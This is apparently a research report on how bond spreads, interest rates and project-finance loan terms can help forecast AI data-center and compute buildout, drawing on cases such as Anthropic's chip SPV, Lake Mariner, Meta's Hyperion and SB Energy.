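In a 2006 draft, Philippon estimated a threefold improvement in fit, so the size of the advantage depends on the details of the calculation. Bond q also improved the draft's equations for individual companies. Lin, Wang and colleagues later found in *Investment, Tobin's q, and Interest Rates* (2017) that credit spreads and bond q predict investment both for individual companies and for the economy as a whole. They argued that bonds are useful predictors because investors are much more likely to misprice shares than debt.

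Bond prices contain much less information about very safe companies than about riskier ones. Suppose a company has assets worth $1,000 million and debts of $100 million. If the assets lose 30% of their value, its lenders still get everything back, and the bond price hardly moves. If the assets had been worth only $120 million, the same 30% fall would leave $84 million, and the lenders would lose $16 million. Alphabet and Microsoft are like the first company, while Oracle and CoreWeave are closer to the second, so bond q should predict investment better for the latter two.

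Bond q may also miss much of the reason for building AI data centers, because a modest chance of very large profits can lead a company to invest more without raising the price of its bonds.

### Default risk and the excess bond premium

Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012), in *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations*, separated default risk from the rest of the credit spread with monthly prices of thousands of US corporate bonds since 1973. For bond k of company i in month t, they calculated the spread

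S_ikt = y_ikt − f_kt

where y is the bond's yield and f is the yield of an imaginary government bond that makes the same payments on the same dates. Matching the payments removes the effect of a bond's length, which makes hyperscalers' long bonds look riskier in simple comparisons. They then fitted

ln S_ikt = −β·D_it + θ·Z_ikt + ε_ikt

Here D is the company's distance to default, meaning how many standard deviations its assets would have to fall before they were worth less than its debts. Z covers features of the bond itself, such as its length, coupon and size, and ε is whatever remains. The fitted equation gives the spread that default risk and the bond's features can account for:

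Ŝ_ikt = exp(−β·D_it + θ·Z_ikt + v/2)

where v is the variance of ε, and the v/2 corrects for the conversion from logarithms. Averaging over all bonds in a month gives S_t and Ŝ_t, and the excess bond premium is the difference:

EBP_t = S_t − Ŝ_t

If the average spread is 200 basis points and the equation accounts for 150, the excess bond premium is 50.

Most of the index's power to predict economic activity came from the excess bond premium rather than from the part that reflects default risk. When the premium rose by about 20 basis points in a quarter for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, real GDP fell to about 0.5% below its trend after five quarters, and investment fell more. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek interpret such a rise as a drop in lenders' capacity to take risk. In the 2007–09 financial crisis, for example, the premium rose as the finances of the broker-dealers that trade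 corporate bonds worsened.

Credit spreads also pass a version of the leading-indicator test set out at the start, which is whether a signal improves a forecast that already uses other data. In NBER's *The Role of Financial Factors in Economic Fluctuations*, Simon Gilchrist describes forecasts that averaged many models, giving more weight to those that had predicted well. These forecasts beat a simple benchmark from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, and the gains came entirely from including credit spreads. That is a short horizon for data centers, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. A forecaster would still have to work out when the capacity that the spending pays for will open.

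S&P Global's figures allow a rough version of the same split. The company resembling Oracle had a spread of 164 basis points, compared with 68 for similarly rated technology companies, so the rating accounts for 68 points and leaves 96 unexplained. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek could treat the unexplained part of an average spread across many companies as a measure of lenders' appetite for risk. For a single company, the unexplained part also includes everything the rating misses, such as the effect of heavy bond sales.

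### How borrowing costs affect one company's spending

Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2007), in *Investment and the Cost of Capital*, matched bond yields to the accounts of the companies that issued the bonds. They then calculated each company's user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of owning equipment, including interest and loss of value. A rise of 1 percentage point in this cost lowered investment, measured as a share of the capital stock, by 0.5 to 0.75 points, and left the capital stock about 1% smaller in the long run. Gilchrist, Zakrajšek and Natalucci (2006), in an earlier version titled *Interest Rates and Investment Redux*, found that a 1-point rise in real interest rates went with a fall in investment of 0.7 to 1.3 points.

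These effects are small next to hyperscalers' current spending. Suppose that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together own $1.5 trillion of buildings and equipment, and that their cost of capital rises by 1 percentage point. The 2007 estimate implies that they would cut yearly investment by $7.5 billion to $11 billion, and the top of the 2006 range implies a cut of nearly $20 billion. Their capex guidance for 2026 is $720 billion to $740 billion, so the cut would be 1% to 3% of that.

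The response could be weaker still for AI chips because they lose value so quickly. At a 5% interest rate, a building that loses 4% of its value a year has a user cost (interest plus depreciation) of 9% a year, and a one-point rise in the rate increases that cost by about a ninth. Chips that last five years lose 20% a year, so their user cost is 25%, and the same rise increases it by only a twenty-fifth.

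These estimates describe companies that could still borrow at some interest rate. They provide little evidence about what happens when lenders refuse, which CoreWeave and the smaller developers are much more likely to face than Alphabet is.

### When cheap credit is a warning

Low spreads help companies build this year, but they may also mean that lenders have stopped being careful. Greenwood and Hanson tested for this by looking at who was borrowing. When lenders relax, the spread on a safe company's bonds might fall from 80 to 70 basis points, while a risky company's falls from 600 to 400. This gives the risky company much more reason to borrow than the safe one, so a larger share of new debt comes from weak borrowers.

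In *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns*, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) compared the default risk of heavy borrowers with that of other companies and tracked the share of new bonds with junk ratings. Borrower quality fell during credit booms. After such periods, corporate bonds of both high and low quality earned low, and often negative, excess returns over government bonds. A large decline in borrower quality was a more reliable sign of an overheated credit market than rapid growth in total credit.

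López-Salido, Stein and Zakrajšek (2017), in *Credit-Market Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, linked overheated credit to the wider economy using US data from 1929 to 2015. They used narrow spreads and a high share of junk bonds in one year to predict how much spreads would widen two years later. This predicted widening went with weaker growth, both in the year when spreads widened and in the year after. Companies also sold less debt and more equity in the year when spreads widened, which suggests that lenders were supplying less credit. If companies had simply wanted less money, they would have had no reason to sell more shares.

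In September 2026, the average US investment-grade spread was close to its lowest in 25 years, so 2026 was a year of cheap credit for most borrowers. If the historical pattern holds, credit would tighten and growth would weaken in 2028 and 2029. Most large data centers that borrow in late 2026 will open in 2028, so cheap credit adds to compute over the next two years. The downturn would reduce chip purchases from about 2029 and new buildings from about 2030. A forecast that ends three years out could therefore include all the benefit of cheap credit and very little of the later decline.

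Signs of the shift from debt to equity are mixed. Alphabet sold shares in 2026 and Oracle planned to, but hyperscalers also sold far more bonds than in 2025, whereas bond sales fall in the historical pattern.

The evidence for this warning is limited, even though the data cover 87 years. The United States had only 14 recessions between 1929 and 2015, some with causes that had little to do with credit, and the sample includes the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. A slowdown in the whole economy also might not reach AI. The method used by López-Salido and colleagues would have rated 2026 as less overheated if applied only to AI companies, whose spreads had widened.

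A forecaster could still use the idea of borrower quality within AI by tracking the share of new AI debt issued by neoclouds and developers with junk ratings. These companies spend borrowed money on construction almost at once, so a rising share would raise the forecast for the next two years and lower it for the years after that.

### What interest rates imply about expectations of AI

Some economists have looked for signs of what investors expect from AI in the government's own interest rate, which credit spreads leave out. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They argue that expecting either one should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect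 to be much richer or not to survive, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

The real interest rate r depends on people's impatience ρ, the growth rate of consumption g, and σ, which measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, 1% growth gives a real rate of 2%, and 30% growth gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ.

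Chow and colleagues compared expected growth with real interest rates, using survey forecasts and bond yields from many countries. When expected ten-year growth rose by 1 percentage point, ten-year real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. Expected growth never explained more than 27% of the variation in rates, and usually explained much less. In their original January 2023 post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

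Rates have risen since then. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He said this makes growth of 30% a year unlikely any time soon but tells economists little about whether AI could raise growth to 5%. The estimates above support this. If investors came to expect growth of 5% instead of 2.5%, the average estimate implies that real rates would rise by about 1.3 points, which is less than the roughly 3.5 points that long-term rates had already risen since the pandemic for mostly unrelated reasons. Government policy also moves real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Stephen Miran, as a Federal Reserve governor, argued that tariffs and other fiscal changes were strongly pushing down the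 natural rate of interest.

The theory has several exceptions, some of which Chow and colleagues list themselves. If AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, they may still value extra money highly when they are rich, and real rates need not rise. Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when the future is less predictable. With uncertain growth, the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − V/(2σ²)

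where V is the variance of growth. If σ is 1 and AI raises expected growth by 1 point, a rise in the standard deviation of growth from 2% to about 14% would cancel the effect completely.

Inequality can raise or lower the interest rates that models predict for transformative AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' jobs and the income goes to households according to their wealth at the time. Households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. If the later model is right, low interest rates would not be evidence against transformative AI.

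### How yields move when AI companies release models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how investors react to AI news. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

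To see whether luck could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with randomly chosen dates. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after correcting for the number of bonds they tested, luck would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. A second test, which shifted the yield data in time, gave 8%. With 30 days on either side, the figures were 13% and 15%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

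They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that made forecasters expect faster progress. The Ramsey rule would predict the opposite if faster progress meant faster growth.

By contrast, corporate bond spreads, which matter more for data center debt, widened by a statistically significant amount around the 13 releases that made forecasters expect slower progress. They narrowed around the other 17, but too little to distinguish from chance. Disappointing AI news therefore seems to make lenders to companies in general more cautious. Because the finding comes from 13 dates and is one of many tests in the paper, it is not yet reliable, but it is a reason to look for the same effect in AI companies' bonds.

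Overlapping dates are a problem for the whole study. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so close together that every trading day that year fell within 30 trading days of one. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it assumes that every release has the same effect on yields. Dropping one release made little difference, but when two or three were dropped, yields still fell and the fall could lose its statistical significance.

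Economists disagree more about what caused the fall than about whether it happened. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, and all 30 together lowered it by 1.47 points. It seems unlikely that three years of rapid AI progress convinced investors the economy would grow so much more slowly, and Andrews and Farboodi call the figures large and the model restrictive. They discuss Maresca's later model, in which the people who buy safe bonds lose out from AI even as the economy grows. Another possibility is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain in safe bonds.

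Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offered another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (The Two Cents, April 2026). If AI speeds up growth, the government will be better able to pay its debts, which makes Treasury bonds safer and lowers their yields. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the cost of insuring US government debt against default mostly did not change around releases.

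The choice of model releases also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell by about 10 basis points around releases of closed models and rose by about 10 around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The total effect was close to zero. Andrews and Farboodi leave Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open-weight, out of their main sample, but they report similar results when they add them. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* accepts the pattern of falling yields and notes that even sceptics of this kind of study have no consistent evidence that AI news has raised rates.

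For a compute forecast, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. A 10-basis-point fall in yields would lower the yearly cost of owning a data center by at most about 0.5%. Government yields also reflect expectations for the whole economy over decades, while a forecaster needs to know what a few companies will build by 2029. These companies could keep increasing their compute several-fold a year without expecting anything close to 30% economic growth.

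Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, use big technology companies' capex to estimate how much growth their plans imply. They find high expected growth with a lot of uncertainty, yet the risk-free rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. Ordinary-looking government bond yields are therefore not a good reason to lower a compute forecast.

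### From hundreds of companies to a few

The older studies work partly because they average spreads over many companies. If one company's bonds make up 1% of an index and their spread rises by 300 basis points, the index rises by 3 basis points. Oracle accounts for perhaps a fifth of the AI bonds, so the same rise in its spread would raise the AI average by 60 basis points. An increase in the AI average could therefore mean that lenders are backing away from AI in general, or only that Oracle has a problem.

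Hyperscalers also depend less on borrowing than the typical company in these studies. Spreads should matter more as borrowing pays for a larger share of their capex, so a weak link between spreads and investment in 2025 would not mean the link will still be weak in 2028.

Wider credit spreads usually precede weaker investment, but the first year of evidence on hyperscalers went the other way. Their spreads began to widen in September 2025, and a year later the quarterly capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was up 84%. Wider spreads may have held back some spending, but anyone who used them to predict a slowdown at these four companies would have been wrong. The most likely reason is that heavy building caused the borrowing that widened the spreads.

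The studies should apply better to neoclouds, developers and Oracle, which have more debt relative to their assets and fewer other sources of money. A forecaster could follow each group separately, subtract the spread on similarly rated companies outside AI, and give most weight to the riskier group. Even then, the forecaster would have only a few borrowers and little more than a year of default insurance prices, too little to estimate a reliable equation. The older studies are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

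Much AI debt has no daily price. Saunders, Spina and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate Loan Spreads and Economic Activity*, note that researchers have concentrated on corporate bonds because the data are available, although a large part of the economy depends on bank debt. They used prices from the market where investors trade corporate loans, and found that these helped predict economic activity even after accounting for bond spreads. Most private credit loans to data centers do not trade even in that market, so a forecaster has to look at the terms that lenders and borrowers agreed to at signing.

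## Loan contracts: what project-finance terms disclose about coming capacity

The terms of a data center loan show how much money the project has, when that money will arrive, and who pays if the building is late or the tenant leaves. Lenders and borrowers settle most of these terms at signing, so the terms are a poor guide to later changes in investors' mood. Borrowers rarely publish whole contracts, so forecasters piece the terms together from company filings, law firms' announcements and press reports.

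### How a special purpose vehicle borrows and repays

A tenant usually starts by signing a long lease for capacity that does not exist yet. A developer or investment fund, called the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV) to own the project and puts in land or some of its own money. The SPV borrows the rest from insurers, private credit funds and banks, using the lease as evidence that it can repay them. It then builds the building or buys the chips, and the tenant normally starts paying rent on delivery. The SPV spends the rent on running costs first, then on interest and principal, and the sponsor keeps whatever is left. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the building or the chips, but usually not the sponsor's other assets.

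Lenders therefore worry that the building may be late or over budget (construction risk) or that the tenant may stop paying (tenant risk). They also worry that chips and buildings may lose value faster than the SPV repays its debt (technology risk), or that a loan may fall due before the rent has repaid it, forcing the SPV to find new lenders (refinancing risk). BIS lists refinancing trouble at these SPVs among the ways losses could spread to the banks that give them credit lines.

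Construction risk matters most to a compute forecast because it changes when capacity arrives. The other risks mostly appear once a data center is running, and its chips can keep working under a new owner or tenant. They affect compute later, by making lenders less willing to fund the next site.

SPVs hold too much debt for a forecaster to ignore. Eufinger and Sakasai estimate hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at $65 billion or more, on top of the $109 billion of bonds the companies sold in 2025. A forecaster who counted only the bonds would miss more than a third of the total.

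### The loan for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic had agreed to lease the Google-designed TPU chips before the $34.5 billion loan existed. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that on June 8, 2026, Broadcom arranged for an investor to take over existing agreements to buy the racks and lease them to a customer. Apollo (2026) announced the loan the next day and described the gigawatt of capacity as an expansion that Anthropic had already made public. Forecasters who knew of the plan therefore learned little from the loan about whether Anthropic wanted the chips, but they did learn the price, the delivery schedule and who would bear any losses.

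Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, which reprints a Bloomberg story, puts the owners' equity in the SPV at $800 million, so debt covers about 98% of the total funding. Lenders would normally refuse to lend so much against equipment that loses value quickly, but they agreed here because Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt.

Banks bought the safest layer of the debt, worth $6 billion, and insurers and other institutions bought the $24 billion layer at 5.75%. Both layers received ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range. Apollo and its partners resold roughly half of the debt to other investors.

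The rates on those two layers contain little information about Anthropic, because their buyers depend mainly on Broadcom. The 8.5% rate on the unsupported $4.5 billion contains more. The formula used earlier for default insurance, h = s / (1 − R), gives a rough upper limit on the chance of default that the unsupported lenders expected. If the whole extra 2.75 points compensated them for expected default losses, the implied chance of default over five years would be about 13% if they expected to recover nothing, and about 20% if they expected to recover 40%. They probably expected a lower chance, since they also wanted a reward for taking the risk.

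If Anthropic misses payments for long enough, the SPV can sell the racks and use the proceeds to repay the supported lenders, and Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed. Broadcom can also take over the lease, which would make sense if other customers wanted the chips. Broadcom's total exposure cannot exceed $29 billion.

Losses for the lenders and Broadcom depend heavily on the racks' resale price. As a simplified example, suppose the SPV has bought all the racks and repays its debt in five equal yearly payments at 6%, and Anthropic stops paying after two years. The SPV still owes about $21.9 billion, of which $19 billion belongs to the supported lenders. If the racks have lost 20% of their value each year, they sell for $22.6 billion and all the lenders are repaid. If they have lost 30% a year, they sell for $17.3 billion. The unsupported lenders then lose everything they are still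 owed, and Broadcom pays about $1.7 billion. If they have lost 40% a year, Broadcom pays about $6.3 billion.

### What the release schedule and the backstop add

The staged release of funds is the most useful term in this contract for a forecaster. The $24 billion due for release by summer 2027 is 70% of the debt, so about 700 megawatts of racks should have arrived by then if the cost per rack stays the same. Apollo described the releases as a "multi-year draw schedule", while Epoch AI expects them to take a little more than a year. A six-month delay would move several hundred megawatts from 2027 into 2028.

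Lenders do not normally announce each release, but Broadcom's accounts may show the progress. Its exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent. If Broadcom reports that exposure every quarter, a forecaster can estimate how many racks have arrived. For example, an exposure of $12 billion in the early months would mean that at least 40% of the racks had arrived.

Broadcom's purchase commitments, disclosed in the same filing, pointed to growth before the June loan did. As of May 3, 2026, the company had promised to buy $55.2 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, in its 2027 fiscal year and $72.9 billion in 2028. The products it sold in the quarter to May cost it $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion at a yearly rate. Some of these purchases are unrelated to AI, but a company that commits to about three times its current yearly costs must expect a very large rise in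 orders. A credit signal is useful only if it adds to supplier data like this, and the June loan mostly confirmed what the commitments already showed.

In October 2026 Broadcom announced another $63 billion for Anthropic's chips, again through an SPV, with deliveries starting in 2027. *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026) reports that about $43.5 billion of this is senior debt with Broadcom's support. If the price stays near $34 billion per gigawatt, the $63 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts of equipment.

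The unsupported share rose from 13% of the debt in June to about 31% of the package in October. That could mean investors had become more comfortable with Anthropic itself. But the comparison is not exact, because only Blackstone has committed to lend the junior part and Broadcom did not publish the conditions of its support.

The chips bought with each loan also need a building. At the average debt per gigawatt on Anthropic's five sites, room for another 1.8 gigawatts would require about $19 billion of construction loans. Since large sites take around two years to build, construction should already have been under way when Broadcom announced the October deal. A forecaster who finds a chip loan but no matching building should assume a delay. The June deal looks less likely to be delayed, because the five sites have room for 1.43 gigawatts and the loan covers only a little more than one gigawatt.

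### Loans that depend on chip prices and rents

Neoclouds also borrow against chips, often without a company like Broadcom behind them. Their lenders have to judge what the chips will earn. If N_t is the income from a chip in year t after running costs, and r is the interest rate, the largest loan that the chip can repay over n years is

L = N_1/(1 + r) + N_2/(1 + r)² + … + N_n/(1 + r)^n

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $14,000 in its first year, and the loan lasts five years at 8.5% interest. If the chip's income falls 30% each year, it can repay a loan of about $32,300, which is more than the chip's price. If income falls 45% a year, it can repay only about $25,300, and the neocloud has to put in at least $4,700 of its own money per chip, or $470 million for 100,000 chips. Lenders who expect lower rental prices can therefore slow a neocloud's purchases by lending less, without raising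 its interest rate.

The length of a chip loan is similarly informative. Repaying $30,000 at 8.5% in equal yearly payments costs about $0.87 per hour of the year over five years, or $1.34 over three. A chip that customers rent only 70% of the time has to earn about $1.24 per rented hour to cover the five-year loan. Shorter loans suggest that lenders distrust the rents in later years, and the higher payments leave the borrower more exposed if rental prices fall early. A forecaster should lower the estimate for neocloud capacity if loans get shorter, even when the announced totals keep growing.

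Lenders can avoid much of this problem if a reliable customer has promised to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Quartz's *The AI boom isn't just a stock market story* makes this point about hyperscalers, whose lenders rely far more on existing cash flow and binding leases than on collateral. The independent analyst Dave Friedman told Quartz that the riskier loans rest on assumptions about resale values, utilization and customers' stability that the available data do not support well. A lender can lose money even when demand for AI is strong if a newer chip makes the old one cheap, and Friedman was not arguing that demand is weak.

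Nvidia is trying to bring in lenders who will accept that risk themselves. In August 2026 it announced a plan with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion over the long term. 황 contrasts this plan, in which investors judge the equipment's value independently, with Broadcom's promise to absorb part of any fall in value. The contrast is incomplete because Nvidia has also agreed to provide credit support for an OpenAI site in Ohio.

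### Construction loans at five sites

Epoch AI lists the debt and server power at each of the five data centers that the neocloud Fluidstack is renting for Anthropic. The debt per megawatt of server power differs greatly from site to site.

| Site | Developer | Server power | Project debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
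| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| All five | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

The chips don't account for the gap, because a separate SPV is paying for them. The developers at Meridian Arc and River Bend may have borrowed a larger share of the cost. At Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $14 million per megawatt for everything except computing hardware, the debt would cover about 55% of the cost at Abernathy and 95% at River Bend. If lenders did advance 95% at River Bend, they must have been very confident in the lease and in Google's support.

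Higher construction costs could also explain higher debt per megawatt. TeraWulf sold its $3.2 billion of bonds in October 2025, and prices for land and equipment rose afterward. According to Quartz, the expected cost of a Michigan data center rose from $10 billion in the autumn of 2025 to about $16 billion some months later. A loan may also cover interest during construction, or power equipment that later buildings will share. Debt per megawatt alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies, and a higher figure does not mean that a site will have more or better chips.

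Debt per megawatt varies among sites, which limits how well a forecaster can estimate capacity from an announced loan. At the average of $10.6 million per megawatt, the $3.25 billion at River Bend would suggest 306 megawatts, a quarter too many, and the $1.3 billion at Abernathy would suggest 122, about a quarter too few. The errors partly cancel across several deals.

The capacity estimate is less accurate for this smaller project. Milbank (2026) advised the developer SB Energy on a $999 million bond for a data center in Austin, Texas, with 50 megawatts of server power. That is about $20 million of debt per megawatt, so using the average from Anthropic's sites would overestimate the data center's capacity by almost 90%. The building is "turnkey", meaning it comes ready for the tenant to install servers, and small sites spread their fixed costs over fewer megawatts.

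### Who pays for delays

TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of Lake Mariner, and Fluidstack pays no rent on a building until TeraWulf delivers it. Meanwhile, the project's $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75% interest, about $21 million a month, so TeraWulf has a strong reason to finish on time. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in exchange for its support, but that support begins only when each lease does. If Fluidstack later defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment toward the debt.

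Lake Mariner's rate is 2 percentage points above the 5.75% on most of Anthropic's chip debt, although Google has even more cash behind its promise than Broadcom. Epoch AI attributes the gap to lenders charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. The loans differ in other ways, such as when the borrowers agreed to them, so the gap is only a rough measure of construction risk. A widening gap across many similar loans would be a better warning that lenders expected construction delays.

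Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner lasts ten years, with two five-year extension options. Repaying $3.2 billion in equal payments at 7.75% would take about $470 million a year over ten years or $320 million over twenty. A developer that spreads repayment over twenty years needs less annual rent, but its lenders then depend on the tenant renewing. If the debt falls due much sooner, the SPV has to refinance it. With a list of those due dates, a forecaster could see in which years old projects will compete with new ones for the same lenders' money.

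Meta financed Hyperion, its data center campus in Louisiana, differently. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the campus and Meta the other 20%, with development costs of about $27 billion. Meta leases the whole campus for four years at a time. It also guarantees the campus's value for the first 16 years, so if it leaves in that period and the campus has lost too much value, it must pay the owners, up to a cap.

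Meta pays for delays, according to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that draws on S&P's analysis. Its rent begins on June 1, 2029 even if the buildings are unfinished, and it gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also covers any construction costs above 105% of the budget.

| | Anthropic's chips | Lake Mariner | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the lease | 5 years | 10 years, with two 5-year extensions | 4 years, with extensions up to 20 |
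| If delivery is late | Lenders hold back money until racks arrive | TeraWulf pays interest without receiving rent | Meta pays rent anyway and receives credits |
| If the tenant stops paying or leaves | Broadcom covers the supported lenders, up to $29 billion | Google covers part of the loss | Meta pays up to a cap if the campus has lost value |

The rent start date is a poor guide to when Hyperion will start computing. Lenders get paid in June 2029 whether or not Meta has finished, so they had little reason to check whether it could. A deadline at Lake Mariner is a better guide, because the developer loses money every month the building is late. But developers usually negotiate deadlines later than their target dates, so forecasters should treat the deadline as closer to a latest date than a best guess.

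The size of the Hyperion debt is also a misleading guide to development spending. Funds managed by PIMCO were the main buyers of $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Clifford Chance (2025), which advised them, and Business Standard reported that investors would add about $2.5 billion of equity. The total is about $8 billion more than Blue Owl's 80% share of development costs, which is $21.6 billion. Interest probably accounts for most of the difference. At 6.5%, the debt costs about $1.8 billion a year, and the SPV receives no rent for more than three and a half years.

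CRE Daily's *AI Infrastructure Drives $2B Pimco Profit In Meta Debt Deal* gives Hyperion's planned size as 5 gigawatts. At $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, the deal's $27 billion would pay for a little under 2 gigawatts, so it most likely covers only a first phase. Filling that phase with computing hardware, at $30 billion per gigawatt, would cost Meta another $58 billion or so, most of it around 2028 and 2029.

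The bonds rose above 110 cents on the dollar within days of the sale. For bonds of that length, a 10% rise in price lowers the yield by roughly 1 percentage point. Buyers had apparently demanded that much extra yield for an unfamiliar structure, then decided that the debt was nearly as safe as Meta's own. The original rate therefore overstated the project's risk.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the company's decision to keep the Hyperion debt off its balance sheet. But EY also listed the decision as a critical audit matter, one requiring especially difficult judgment, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Forecasters have to add Hyperion's construction spending to Meta's reported capex and avoid counting the chips twice when Meta buys them.

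The delay between a loan and the compute it pays for varies widely among these deals. Anthropic's chip lenders signed in June 2026, and the first racks were due within weeks. SB Energy sold its Austin bonds in May 2026 and expected its first rent late that year. Hyperion's investors committed money in October 2025, 44 months before Meta's rent begins. Applying a single lag to all of a quarter's loans would put a lot of capacity in the wrong year.

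### Signed capacity and capacity under construction

SB Energy, a solar developer that SoftBank controls and that moved into AI data centers in 2025, filed a prospectus to sell shares on September 1, 2026. The prospectus is useful because US securities rules require companies to describe their projects more carefully there than in a press release. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* reports its main figures. The company had 8.8 gigawatts of server power in its portfolio, but only 0.8 gigawatts was under construction. Tenants had signed for the other 8 gigawatts, but SB Energy had not started building them.

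Quartr breaks the portfolio down by site. Cosmos, the campus in Austin, has 50 megawatts, Milam County, also in Texas, has 753, and PORTS-Pike, on federal land in Ohio, has the remaining 8 gigawatts. SB Energy had no data center in operation when it filed. Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Cosmos had all the permits it needed for construction and that the company expected its first data center revenue from the 50 megawatts there. SB Energy could therefore have had less than 1% of its portfolio running by the end of 2026.

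If tenants filled everything with Vera Rubin chips, the capacity under construction would hold about 2.3 million H100 equivalents and the unbuilt Ohio campus about 23 million. Both would count as "contracted" in a headline. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has $430 billion of contracted future data center revenue, while its actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $138.7 million and came from its other businesses.

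PORTS-Pike also depends on a 9.2-gigawatt gas power plant. SB Energy said in the filing that another SoftBank affiliate was developing the plant, and that nobody had financed it, contracted for it or begun to build it. The plant still needed permits. Latitude Media expects the campus to open in 2028 at the earliest and doubts that the regional grid could power the campus instead. A forecaster looking three years ahead should therefore give the Ohio lease very little weight until lenders fund the power plant.

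OpenAI's lease with SB Energy is a real commitment, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a lease between unrelated companies would be, because OpenAI and Nvidia both profit if SB Energy succeeds. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes the 20-year lease for all 8 gigawatts. Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment and will provide credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to extend it to the rest. It will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already include OpenAI. OpenAI received warrants (rights to buy shares) worth $5.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and SB Energy's prospectus lists being "substantially dependent on OpenAI" as a risk.

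Capacity figures for the same site also differ, probably mostly because some are for total power and others for server power alone. In January 2026 OpenAI gave the size of the Milam County site as 1.2 gigawatts, while the prospectus lists 753 megawatts, a larger gap than cooling and electrical losses normally explain. PORTS-Pike appears as both 10 gigawatts and 8. In October, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the share sale might slip into the next year.

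### Can suppliers keep lending their credit?

The timing of Anthropic's loans, as well as their size, supports Epoch AI's argument that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders made many of their commitments in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. By May, its annualized revenue had risen from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. If investors would fund a much smaller Anthropic, they should fund larger projects for bigger companies. Each loan that is repaid on schedule also gives lenders a payment record for judging the next one.

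The case is clearly a weak sample because Anthropic was the fastest-growing borrower available. Its lenders also took little of the risk on their own. Broadcom or Google backs at least part of the payments on $45.2 billion of the $49.7 billion in debt, leaving about 9% without support. The study appeared in August 2026, just before some other borrowers began to delay or shelve deals. Epoch AI's condition that established companies must be willing to share the risk covers part of this objection.

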